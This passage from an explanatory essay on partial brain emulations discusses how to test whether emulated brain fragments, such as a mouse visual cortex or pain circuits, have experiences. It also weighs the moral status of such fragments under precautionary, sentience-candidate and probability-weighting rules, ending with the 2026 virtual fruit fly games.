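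Watanabe argues that the living hemisphere has too little detail about the other half of the scene to produce the experience alone. But that hemisphere can already talk about that half of the scene using signals from the other hemisphere, as the speaking hemisphere does in an ordinary brain. If the artificial hemisphere sent the same signals, the person would describe a complete scene even if the artificial hemisphere experienced nothing. Trying it might convince a person, but the objections to Chalmers's replacement arguments are also reasons to doubt that conviction.

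Another drawback of both tests is that they end a partial emulation's isolation. An emulated visual cortex joined to a living brain would regain its loops with the thalamus, and other regions would again use its outputs. It might help someone see while connected but have no visual experience alone. Under integrated information theory's exclusion rule, it could instead have experiences alone and lose them when it joined a larger system.

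Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner have also suggested a test that needs no surgery. According to *Artificial Consciousness as Interface Representation* (2025), researchers would cut an AI system off from sources such as the internet during development and see whether it began to talk about its own experience. The test suits neither a mouse emulation, which cannot talk, nor an emulated human, who would remember other people's talk about consciousness.

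### Comparison with the living original

*Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) notes that researchers can alter and compare artificial systems in ways that would be impossible or unethical in living brains. An emulation has the additional advantage of a living original, or at least of living animals of the same kind. Researchers could do the same three things to a region in the animal and in the model:

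- Silence it, and check whether the animal and the complete emulation lose the same abilities.
- Stimulate it, and check whether activity spreads in the same way. If the original is a person, they can also say what they experienced.
- Isolate it, and check whether both versions settle into the same activity.

An isolated human hemisphere stays in a sleep-like state, so if an emulated hemisphere stayed in a wake-like state with no input from below the cortex, its builders should suspect an error rather than a discovery about consciousness.

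*State-dependent brain responsiveness* describes a measurement that would suit a single cortical area. Researchers played 50 sounds to mice and recorded the same neurons in the auditory cortex while the mice were awake and under anaesthesia. Under anaesthesia, the patterns evoked by the sounds resembled spontaneous patterns. In awake mice, evoked and spontaneous patterns were almost uncorrelated, and different sounds evoked distinct patterns. An emulator could make the same comparison in case B by alternating recorded images with periods of background input.

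These comparisons make it much harder for a trained output to mislead, because the model has to match the animal's internal activity under conditions its builders did not use to fit it. The comparisons do not show whether the living region would have experiences in isolation, or whether a computer copy would share them.

### Removing a brain step by step

With a complete emulation, researchers could look for the point at which an experience might stop. Suppose they trained a mouse to lick a spout whenever it saw a faint striped pattern, then scanned its brain and built case A, the complete mouse emulation in a virtual body. They would choose a contrast at which the virtual mouse licked on about half the trials, and save the emulation's state. They would then remove parts in turn, and at each stage show the same patterns and add test pulses.

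| Part removed | What researchers could measure | What they would have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Licking, complexity and neural activity, all compared with living mice | Whether a computer can have experiences |
| Cerebellum | Accuracy and timing of licking | Whether clumsy licking hides normal sight |
| Frontal cortex | Licking, and activity in the visual areas | Whether the mouse has stopped seeing or only stopped responding |
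| Body | Visual activity and its response to pulses | Whether sight continues without any action |
| Brainstem | Whether the cortex stays in a wake-like state on substitute signals | Whether the brainstem did more than keep it awake |
| Thalamus | How far the effects of a pulse still spread | Whether the lost loops were part of seeing |

The last stage also removes everything else outside the visual cortex, leaving case B. At each stage, the researchers could leave the missing part out or replace it with either a recording or a program that responds. With five removable parts, each either intact or in one of these three conditions, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 versions to compare. Removing the parts in only one order could miss important combinations. For example, two regions might each be able to support the experience alone, so removing either one would appear harmless.

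If exact recordings replace the missing parts of a deterministic model, the remaining neurons' ordinary activity doesn't change, so any measure of that activity must give the same result whether or not the experience has gone. A pulse would reveal a difference, because a recorded thalamus cannot respond to it. *Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions* attributes part of the change in its complexity scores to exchanges between cortex and thalamus, so the score would probably fall if a recording replaced the thalamus. The fall would show that the loop between cortex and thalamus had gone, but determining whether an experience had gone too would require a theory of consciousness.

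Behavioural evidence is also lost early, perhaps as soon as the frontal cortex is removed. Researchers could partly make up for this by reconnecting the missing parts and asking the emulated person what they experienced while those parts were disconnected, as sleep researchers wake people and ask about their dreams. This would require an emulated person, and synapses in the isolated part that could change to record what happened. If the person remembered a flash from that period, it would be some evidence that the isolated part had consciously seen it. But the isolated part might have stored the flash unconsciously, and the person might have first experienced it when remembering it.

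### The tests applied to the three cases

| Test | Case A: whole mouse | Case B: visual cortex | Case C: pain circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity index | Comparable with living mice | Measurable, but with no valid cutoff | No established meaning |
| Indicator checklist | As many as a living mouse | Recurrence, but few others | Depends on the circuits included |
| Chip or joined brain | Unnecessary for observing behaviour | Would end the isolation | Would end the isolation |
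| Comparison with the original | Brain and behaviour | Brain activity only | Brain activity only |

If case A passed the tests, people who accept that computers can have experiences would have almost the same evidence of experience in it as in a living mouse. The results would not give people who think only living things can be conscious a reason to change their minds, because the tests measure only what the emulation does.

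For case B, a clear failure would be the most useful result. If pulses caused only brief, uniform responses and evoked patterns looked like spontaneous ones, the cortex would resemble that of an anaesthetised mouse, and there would be a fairly good reason to doubt that it saw anything. Complex responses would remove that reason, but they would not show that the cortex could see alone. Repeating the pulses with a live model of the thalamus in place of the recording would show how much the complexity depended on the missing loop between cortex and thalamus.

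Case C is the hardest to test. Casali and colleagues designed their index to measure interactions between cortical areas and the thalamus, and a set of pain circuits might include little or no cortex. A low score might only reflect the circuits' small size. Comparing the model with living mice is more promising, because researchers could check whether the amygdala cells that Corder and colleagues silenced have active counterparts in the model. But those cells may drive escape without producing the unpleasantness of pain.

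Researchers might try connecting the circuits' output to the matching neurons of a living mouse. If the mouse avoided the place where this happened, the signals would be unpleasant to the mouse, but they might not be unpleasant to the circuits that sent them. Letting the circuits control their own input would not help much either. If they learned to turn down the signals from the imaginary injury, this would not show whether they felt pain, because a thermostat regulates heat in a similar way to how an animal in pain tries to reduce it.

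## The moral status of partial emulations

A laboratory could apply every available test to case C, the mouse pain circuits connected to a small program, and not know whether the circuits feel pain, but it would still have to decide whether to run them. That decision depends on what would matter about such a fragment if it did have experiences, and on how people should act when they cannot find out whether it does.

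### What could give a fragment moral status

Suppose case C feels pain but has no memory of the previous second, no plans and no idea of itself. Its circuits can neither dread the next pulse nor take comfort in knowing that the experiment will end. If sentience is enough for moral status, their pain still matters morally. The laboratory would then have a reason to stop the pain but little reason to keep the circuits running, because deleting them would deprive them of nothing good.

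If any experience is enough for moral status, the mouse visual cortex running on recorded signals (case B) would also have that status if it saw anything. But it is hard to say what anyone would owe it, because nothing it saw would please or bother it, so no image would be better for it than another. This is a reason to doubt that experience without valence is enough.

Other accounts base moral status on interests. In *Robots with Moral Status?* (2022), the philosopher David DeGrazia defends such an account against the traditional view that belonging to the human species is central to moral status. The circuits in case C have an interest in the pain ending if a state can be bad for a being just because it feels bad. But if an interest requires wanting something, a fragment without desires has no interests.

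The philosopher Peter Carruthers goes further and argues that feelings are not what matters. His example is Phenumb, who is like an ordinary human except that he feels nothing when he gets what he wants or fails to. Carruthers thinks we should still sympathise with Phenumb when a project fails, because the harm lies in his thwarted desire. Gidney explains in *The Moral Status of Whole Brain Emulations* that Carruthers would extend this concern to a being with no experiences at all, including one in an unfelt state that worked just like pain. Gidney replies that if two beings differed only in whether they were conscious, interfering with the conscious one would generally be worse.

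Whichever view of Phenumb is right, his case is a weak guide to fragments, because he has projects and asks for help with them, while a set of pain circuits has no projects to thwart. An account based on agency would protect a whole emulated animal, perhaps even an unconscious one, but probably not case C.

Other views base moral status on origin. Some environmental ethicists tie it to being natural and uncreated, which excludes every emulation. Others include anything that belongs to a conscious species. But a part of an animal is not a member of its species, so a copied visual cortex would not qualify even if the original were human. Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Mara Garza reject both ideas in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. They argue that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status, and they challenge anyone who treats two beings differently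 to name a relevant difference between them.

If a fragment came from a particular person, that person might have a claim to decide what happens to it, as patients do with tissue that surgeons remove. That claim would protect the donor's wishes and privacy, but it would not show that the fragment mattered for its own sake.

| Ground of moral status | Fragment that only feels pain | Fragment that only sees |
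|---|---|---|
| Sentience | Yes | No |
| Any experience | Yes | Yes |
| Interests | Yes, if feeling bad is enough | No |
| Agency or desires | Probably not | No |
| Species membership | Probably not | Probably not |

Sentience is the most plausible of these grounds for giving a fragment moral status. Pain seems bad while it lasts, whether or not the sufferer remembers it or has a wider life that it could make worse. The calculations below therefore count only experiences that feel bad.

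### Three rules for acting under uncertainty

People often have to treat something with care before they know whether it is a moral patient. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* gives the example of a doctor who does not know whether a patient in a coma can still suffer. The doctor should not inject a drug that would cause agony if the patient can. Bradley and Saad (2025) say more generally, in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, that a system merits moral consideration if our evidence leaves a non-negligible chance that it is a moral patient.

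The main example is Emma, an imaginary emulation averaged from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first her processing is so incoherent that she can hardly be said to have beliefs or desires, and it is unclear whether she is conscious. Later she resembles someone dreaming or in psychosis, with a disjointed stream of sensations and emotions. A partial emulation might be in a similar condition permanently.

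Saying that such a system merits consideration does not settle how much. Three rules give different answers.

Sandberg (2014) proposes the strictest principle, that of assuming the most, in *Ethics of brain emulations*, which judges the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. According to BioEdge, the paper's central instruction is to treat an emulation as if it might have "the same mental properties as the original system". Under this principle, pinching an emulated mouse's tail is cruel if it would be cruel to do the same to a living mouse.

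The philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes a more flexible approach in his 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience*. He calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence meets two conditions:

- It shows a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore.
- It says enough about what might harm the system for people to design precautions and assess them.

A system that falls short of being a sentience candidate but might qualify after more research is an "investigation priority". Candidates are owed precautions in proportion to the risk. Birch wants panels of ordinary citizens, informed by experts, to judge what is proportionate. They would ask whether a precaution is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, reasonably necessary and consistent with how society treats similar risks. The approach does not require anyone to estimate the probability of sentience.

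Weighting by probability does require a number. For a painful experiment, the simplest version is:

expected suffering = p × s × n × h

Here p is the chance that the system feels anything bad, s is how bad the feeling would be, n is the number of copies and h is how many hours each copy runs. If s is set to 1 for a mouse in the pain that the experiment imitates, the result is in hours of that mouse pain.

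### What the rules imply for the three cases

Sandberg's rule applies easily to case A, the complete mouse emulation, because the original system is a mouse. For an emulation of part of a brain, "the original system" is ambiguous. If it means the whole animal, a laboratory would have to assume that an emulated visual cortex can feel pain, although it contains none of the circuits for pain. It makes more sense to assume that an emulated part has whatever experiences the original part helps the animal to have. The emulation in case B would then see, and the one in case C would feel pain whenever the same activity in a mouse would accompany pain.

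To compare this with weighting, suppose a laboratory runs one copy of each case for 100 hours. In this example, which uses invented numbers, there is a 40% chance that a computer can have experiences at all. If it can, the chance that the model feels something bad is 90% for case A, 1% for case B and 20% for case C. If the model does feel something bad, it is mild discomfort in cases A and B (s = 0.1) and full pain throughout in case C.

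| | Chance of feeling something bad | Expected suffering, weighted by probability | Suffering if one assumes the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: whole mouse | 36% | 3.6 hours | 10 hours |
| Case B: visual cortex | 0.4% | 0.04 hours | None |
| Case C: pain circuits | 8% | 8 hours | 100 hours |

Case C is much less likely than case A to feel anything, but it is the worse case under both rules because pain is all it could feel. A laboratory that protected only its most lifelike models would therefore leave out the models that need protection more.

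The rules give different answers about whether to run case C. Suppose the experiment would spare living mice 50 hours of the same pain in total. Under Sandberg's rule, the laboratory counts as causing 100 hours of pain to prevent 50, so it should not go ahead. With weighting, the expected pain is only 8 hours, less than the 50 prevented, so the experiment should go ahead.

Under Birch's approach, there would be a good argument for treating case C as a sentience candidate if the circuits included the brainstem and thalamic loops that seem most likely to produce unpleasantness. The laboratory would then have to consider whether weaker signals or shorter runs would give the same information, and a panel would decide whether the benefit justified the remaining risk. If the circuits only relayed signals to the cortex, as those in Pasca's assembloid do, case C might be only an investigation priority.

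Case B produces a different disagreement. If we assume the most, we still have no reason to limit it, since sight is not unpleasant for a mouse, and Birch's approach would probably not count it as a candidate. Under weighting, its tiny risk adds up across copies, so a thousand copies would have an expected total of 40 hours, five times that of case C. If each copy really carries that risk, it is hard to justify ignoring the total, though someone who distrusts such small probabilities will see this result as a flaw in weighting.

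All three rules protect case A. A laboratory that weighted by probability would count case A's discomfort at 36% of a living mouse's, while one that followed Sandberg's rule would count it in full.

The weakness of weighting is that no experiment supports the 20% for case C. A researcher who chose 2% would lower the expected harm from 8 hours to 0.8, and a critic who chose 60% would raise it to 24. Birch's approach avoids false precision, but two panels might reach different verdicts on the same model. Sandberg's rule is the easiest to apply and the hardest to interpret in one's own favour, which matters a good deal when the people judging the risk also want to run the experiment.

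### Whether assuming the most would block useful research

Critics can object that emulation is valuable partly because it could replace animal experiments. If an emulated mouse had the same protection as a living one, laboratories would have less reason to switch, and living mice, which almost certainly feel pain, would continue to suffer. Building an emulation would also involve running thousands of faulty versions, each of which might need ethical review.

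One reply is that laboratories could still experiment on emulated mice if they treated them like living ones. They already use living mice under rules that require them to justify and limit suffering, and the same rules could cover emulations. Experiments on emulations could also cause less suffering. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* describes Sandberg's approach as "better safe than sorry" and mentions virtual painkillers, or leaving out the systems that produce pain. A virtual drug could act on chosen neurons without the side effects of a real one.

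This answers the objection for research on vision or movement, where pain is incidental. It is less convincing for research on pain itself, which would be pointless if the painkiller worked, so the rule would prevent some experiments that weighting allows.

Faulty emulations are also a reason for more caution. Gizmodo quotes an argument from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger that the first machines to have experiences would probably have severe deficits and might consciously suffer from them. These machines would have nobody to speak for them on an ethics committee. Many partial emulations would have severe deficits by design.

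The rule of assuming the most needs a minimum fidelity for what counts as an emulation, because otherwise it would protect any program with a few neurons copied from an animal. Sandberg recalls in Live Science that one artificial network was simpler than the metabolic networks of the bacteria he was "no doubt squashing" as he walked. He still concluded that a complex enough network might be worth caring about.

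### Whether an intact brain already holds several subjects

If part of a brain can have experiences when it runs alone, it might also have them inside the intact brain. This is the Conscious Subsystems Hypothesis from the first section. Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, set out an argument for it:

1. Some neural subsystems would be conscious if they operated in isolation.
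2. If a subsystem would be conscious in isolation, it is also conscious as part of a larger conscious system.
3. Therefore, some neural subsystems are conscious.

The first premise is close to the claim that some partial emulations would have experiences. Block's "China brain" thought experiment, in which the people of China use two-way radios to act as the neurons of a brain, supports the second. If the whole system were conscious, its members would not stop being conscious because they had joined it. Some philosophers avoid the conclusion by ruling out conscious systems made of other conscious systems, and integrated information theory's exclusion rule has the same effect.

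If both premises are true, a complete mouse emulation might already contain one subject that sees and another that feels pain, and pruning it to its visual cortex would leave only the one that sees. If only the first premise is true, pruning could create a new subject.

The hypothesis matters for weighting because a large number of subjects can outweigh a small probability. A human brain has about 400 times as many neurons as a chicken's 220 million. Suppose there is one conscious subsystem for every 220 million neurons, and someone gives each premise a 20% chance. The expected number of subjects in a human brain is then:

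0.2 × 0.2 × 400 + (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) × 1 ≈ 17

If each subsystem had 10,000 neurons, as many as some small insects have, a human brain would contain 8.6 million of them. A 20% chance for each premise, and another 20% for subsystems of that size, gives an expected 68,801 subjects in a human and 177 in a chicken.

Fischer and colleagues advise against acting on these sums. They argue that even a ratio of 400 to 1 would probably not give donors who want to reduce suffering a reason to shift spending from chickens to people. By the estimates they cite, the best campaigns for chickens do at least 5,000 times as much good per dollar as the best health charities, if chicken and human welfare count equally. They add that anyone willing to believe in tiny conscious subsystems should also take tiny animals more seriously, including the 1.5 to 2.5 million mites on an average human body.

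They also doubt the first premise, because finding a neural correlate of consciousness in a subsystem does not show that the subsystem is conscious. Functionalism does not show this either, because it requires a conscious state to have the right relations to inputs, behaviour and other mental states. A patch of human brain with as many neurons as a fly's brain is unlikely to work like one, because it evolved to contribute to a person rather than to control a whole animal.

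This last argument is weaker against case C than against an arbitrary patch of neurons, because evolution did shape pain circuits to make injuries matter to the animal. It is still a good reason not to count subjects by dividing up neurons. Even if some subsystems are conscious, their experiences may have no valence, or may be unrelated to what the whole animal feels.

The most general reason for restraint is that the probabilities are "fragile", Fischer and colleagues' term for probabilities that a new argument could easily change. For example, someone could propose the opposite theory, that smaller brains have more intense feelings because they have fewer ways to control them. Case A has the same problem. A mouse's 70 million neurons would make 7,000 subsystems of 10,000 neurons each, and a 1% chance that all of these are conscious would raise the expected number of subjects from one to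 about 71. That guess would outweigh every other figure in the calculation, so a laboratory should not let it decide what it does.

### Copies and fractions of an experience

Even if each brain has only one subject, a computer can run the same emulation many times. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a summary of Sandberg's paper, lists the status of parallel copies as an unresolved question, including what happens if someone "kills" one version while others keep running.

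In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that two brains in exactly the same state have two separate experiences rather than sharing one. His reason is partly moral. If the universe is large enough, every experience a human brain can have probably occurs somewhere. If duplicates added nothing, few people could accept the consequence that torturing someone would add no suffering to the world because the same agony would already exist elsewhere.

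If Bostrom is right, running case C a hundred times from the same starting state with the same inputs would cause a hundred times as much pain, although researchers would learn nothing new after the first run. They could avoid the additional pain by saving the results of the first run and consulting the file instead of running the case again.

Bostrom then considers intermediate cases, on the assumption that the right computation is enough for experience. His example is a computer that carries out every step of an emulation on two processors to catch errors. The emulation runs twice if the processors share no components and once if they share all of them. Engineers could choose any degree of sharing in between, or make some components of the second processor unreliable. Bostrom concludes that the number of experiences need not be whole, so there might be one and a half experiences of the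 same pain.

Half an experience in this sense is the same in quality as a whole one, including its vividness, but there is less of it. Joe, the patient in Chalmers's argument whose brain is half replaced, could also be described as having a smaller quantity of fully vivid red experience.

It may be better to say that some cases have no definite answer, as Mogensen does about Joe, than to say that there are one and a half pains. The practical problem is similar either way. An engineer who adds a second processor to case C for reliability might raise its expected suffering from 8 hours to as much as 16, and nothing in the model's output would show the increase.

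### Emulations built without suffering

Some people building emulations might try to avoid the problem by leaving out whatever makes pain unpleasant. Adam Shriver, who also worked on the subsystems report, similarly argued in 2009 that if people will not give up factory farming, they should replace its animals with ones engineered not to suffer from pain. He cited evidence that the anterior cingulate cortex helps make pain unpleasant, and that mice lacking certain genes still reacted to sudden pain but showed less behaviour suggesting they minded it. The engineered animals would keep enough sensation to protect themselves from injury.

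The proposal met several objections, which apply to emulations with varying force:

- Farm animals also suffer from fear, boredom and confinement. A complete emulation might too, but an isolated visual cortex probably could not.
- Changing the animals makes it easier to go on treating them badly. A laboratory that thought its emulations were painless might likewise stop checking.
- Treating an animal as something to adjust for our convenience may be disrespectful even if the animal is better off. It is harder to see how this would apply to a fragment that was never an animal.
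- The change might not work.

The last objection is the most serious for someone building an emulation. Roger is missing almost all of his anterior cingulate cortex but still finds pain extremely unpleasant, so deleting that region from an emulation could leave the suffering in place. If the emulation's synapses can change, other circuits might also take over the region's role in time, as they may have done in Roger's brain, and an emulation that felt no pain at first could begin to feel it.

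Whether a successful removal harms anyone depends on when it happens. The philosopher Clare Palmer pointed out in 2011 that an animal engineered from the start to lack a capacity may never have been able to exist with it. The engineer has created a different animal rather than taken something from an existing one. Someone who emulates only a visual cortex is in much the same position, because the cortex was never part of a more complete emulation. By contrast, deleting pain circuits from a running emulation changes a subject that may already exist. Even then, losing pain would not usually harm the subject in a safe virtual world, but losing pleasure as well would.

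The worst outcome would be an emulation that still suffered but could no longer show it. This could happen if a builder deleted the amygdala cells that Corder and colleagues silenced in mice, since those cells may only drive the behavior that unpleasantness causes. The emulated mouse would look calm whether or not it still suffered.

A builder could reduce this risk by removing parts that several lines of evidence link to feeling, and not just to escape behaviour, and by not treating calm behaviour as proof that the removal worked. Leaving out awareness altogether would be safer, but nobody knows how to do that. Cortex in a state like deep sleep probably has little or no experience, but a visual cortex in that state would be of little use for studying sight. If the research needs only the right outputs, a simulation such as the digital twin of mouse visual cortex is a better choice than a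 partial emulation.

### Proposed safeguards

Most proposals start from the rules for animal research. *The Interests of Digital Minds* suggests adapting the "three Rs", under which researchers replace animals where they can, reduce the number they use and refine their methods to cause less suffering. It warns that some animal guidelines may not suit digital minds, because digital minds may differ from animals. For a partial emulation, replacement could mean using a simulation. Reduction would mean limiting copies and repeated runs as well as the number of models. Refinement could include weaker pain signals, virtual painkillers and an automatic stop.

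Others want to restrict the research itself. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) describes proposals ranging from Metzinger's ban on work towards artificial consciousness to the milder precautions favoured by the philosopher John Basl. Bradley and Saad want developers to delay systems like Emma until they have resolved the ethical problems.

Chomanski argues that even an emulation that did not suffer would be extremely vulnerable. Someone is vulnerable in this sense if they need something to flourish and can get it from only one person, who is free to withhold it. An emulation depends on its operator for its entire environment, and anyone with access to the computer can alter, copy or erase it. He thinks that whether it is right to create something so vulnerable depends on whether others can be expected to exploit it, so protection has to come from institutions as well as individual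 conscience. He expects several competing institutions to do this better than one central authority.

Competition among hosts might help an emulated person who could complain or move to another host. A partial emulation can't do either, and it can't show an outsider that something is wrong. It would need someone independent of its operator to inspect the model and its logs, with the power to stop a run.

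### The "tortured" flies of 2026

Some people were already worried about virtual animals in September 2026, when programmers connected the male fly connectome to video games. Mineault reports that one Reddit user said the virtual fly was being tortured, and replies that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Qubit's Hungarian article *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra* ("Of course someone has already connected a fruit fly's brain to Doom", 2026) also says that no conscious being suffers in these projects. It explains that a connectome is a map of connections, not a recording of a working brain. It also reports that someone felt sorry for the flies and built them a heaven of flowering meadows and endless fruit trees.

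Under Sandberg's rule, how users should treat the game networks depends on whether the networks are faithful enough to count as emulations, which they probably are not. If they were, users should treat them like living flies. That would give them little legal protection, since British and European rules on animal experiments cover vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives but not insects. Even so, someone who would not hurt a real fly for fun should not stimulate the PPL101 neurons for fun either.

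Birch counts insects as sentience candidates, but evidence about living flies does not transfer to a network that models every neuron with the same simplified rule. Researchers could reasonably treat better fly emulations as an investigation priority. In the meantime, avoiding simulated punishment that serves no purpose might be a proportionate precaution, and it would take programmers almost no effort.

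Weighting possible suffering by its probability and severity gives a small number that is hard to trust. Suppose a thousand copies run for 100 hours each, and an hour of a fly's pain is 1% as bad as an hour of a mouse's. If the chance that the network feels pain is one in a million, the expected suffering is equivalent to 0.001 hours of mouse pain, or about four seconds. If the chance is one in a thousand, the figure rises to one hour. Neither figure would justify much alarm, though wider use or better models could change that.

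Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, thinks the connectome is unlikely to be sentient and does not want the experiments to stop, noting that scientists have bred and etherised countless millions of real fruit flies. But the lack of respect troubles him. He asks what people will do when the copy comes from a cat or a human baby, if they have become used to treating a copied nervous system as a toy. His argument gives programmers a reason to form more respectful habits now, even if virtual flies feel nothing.
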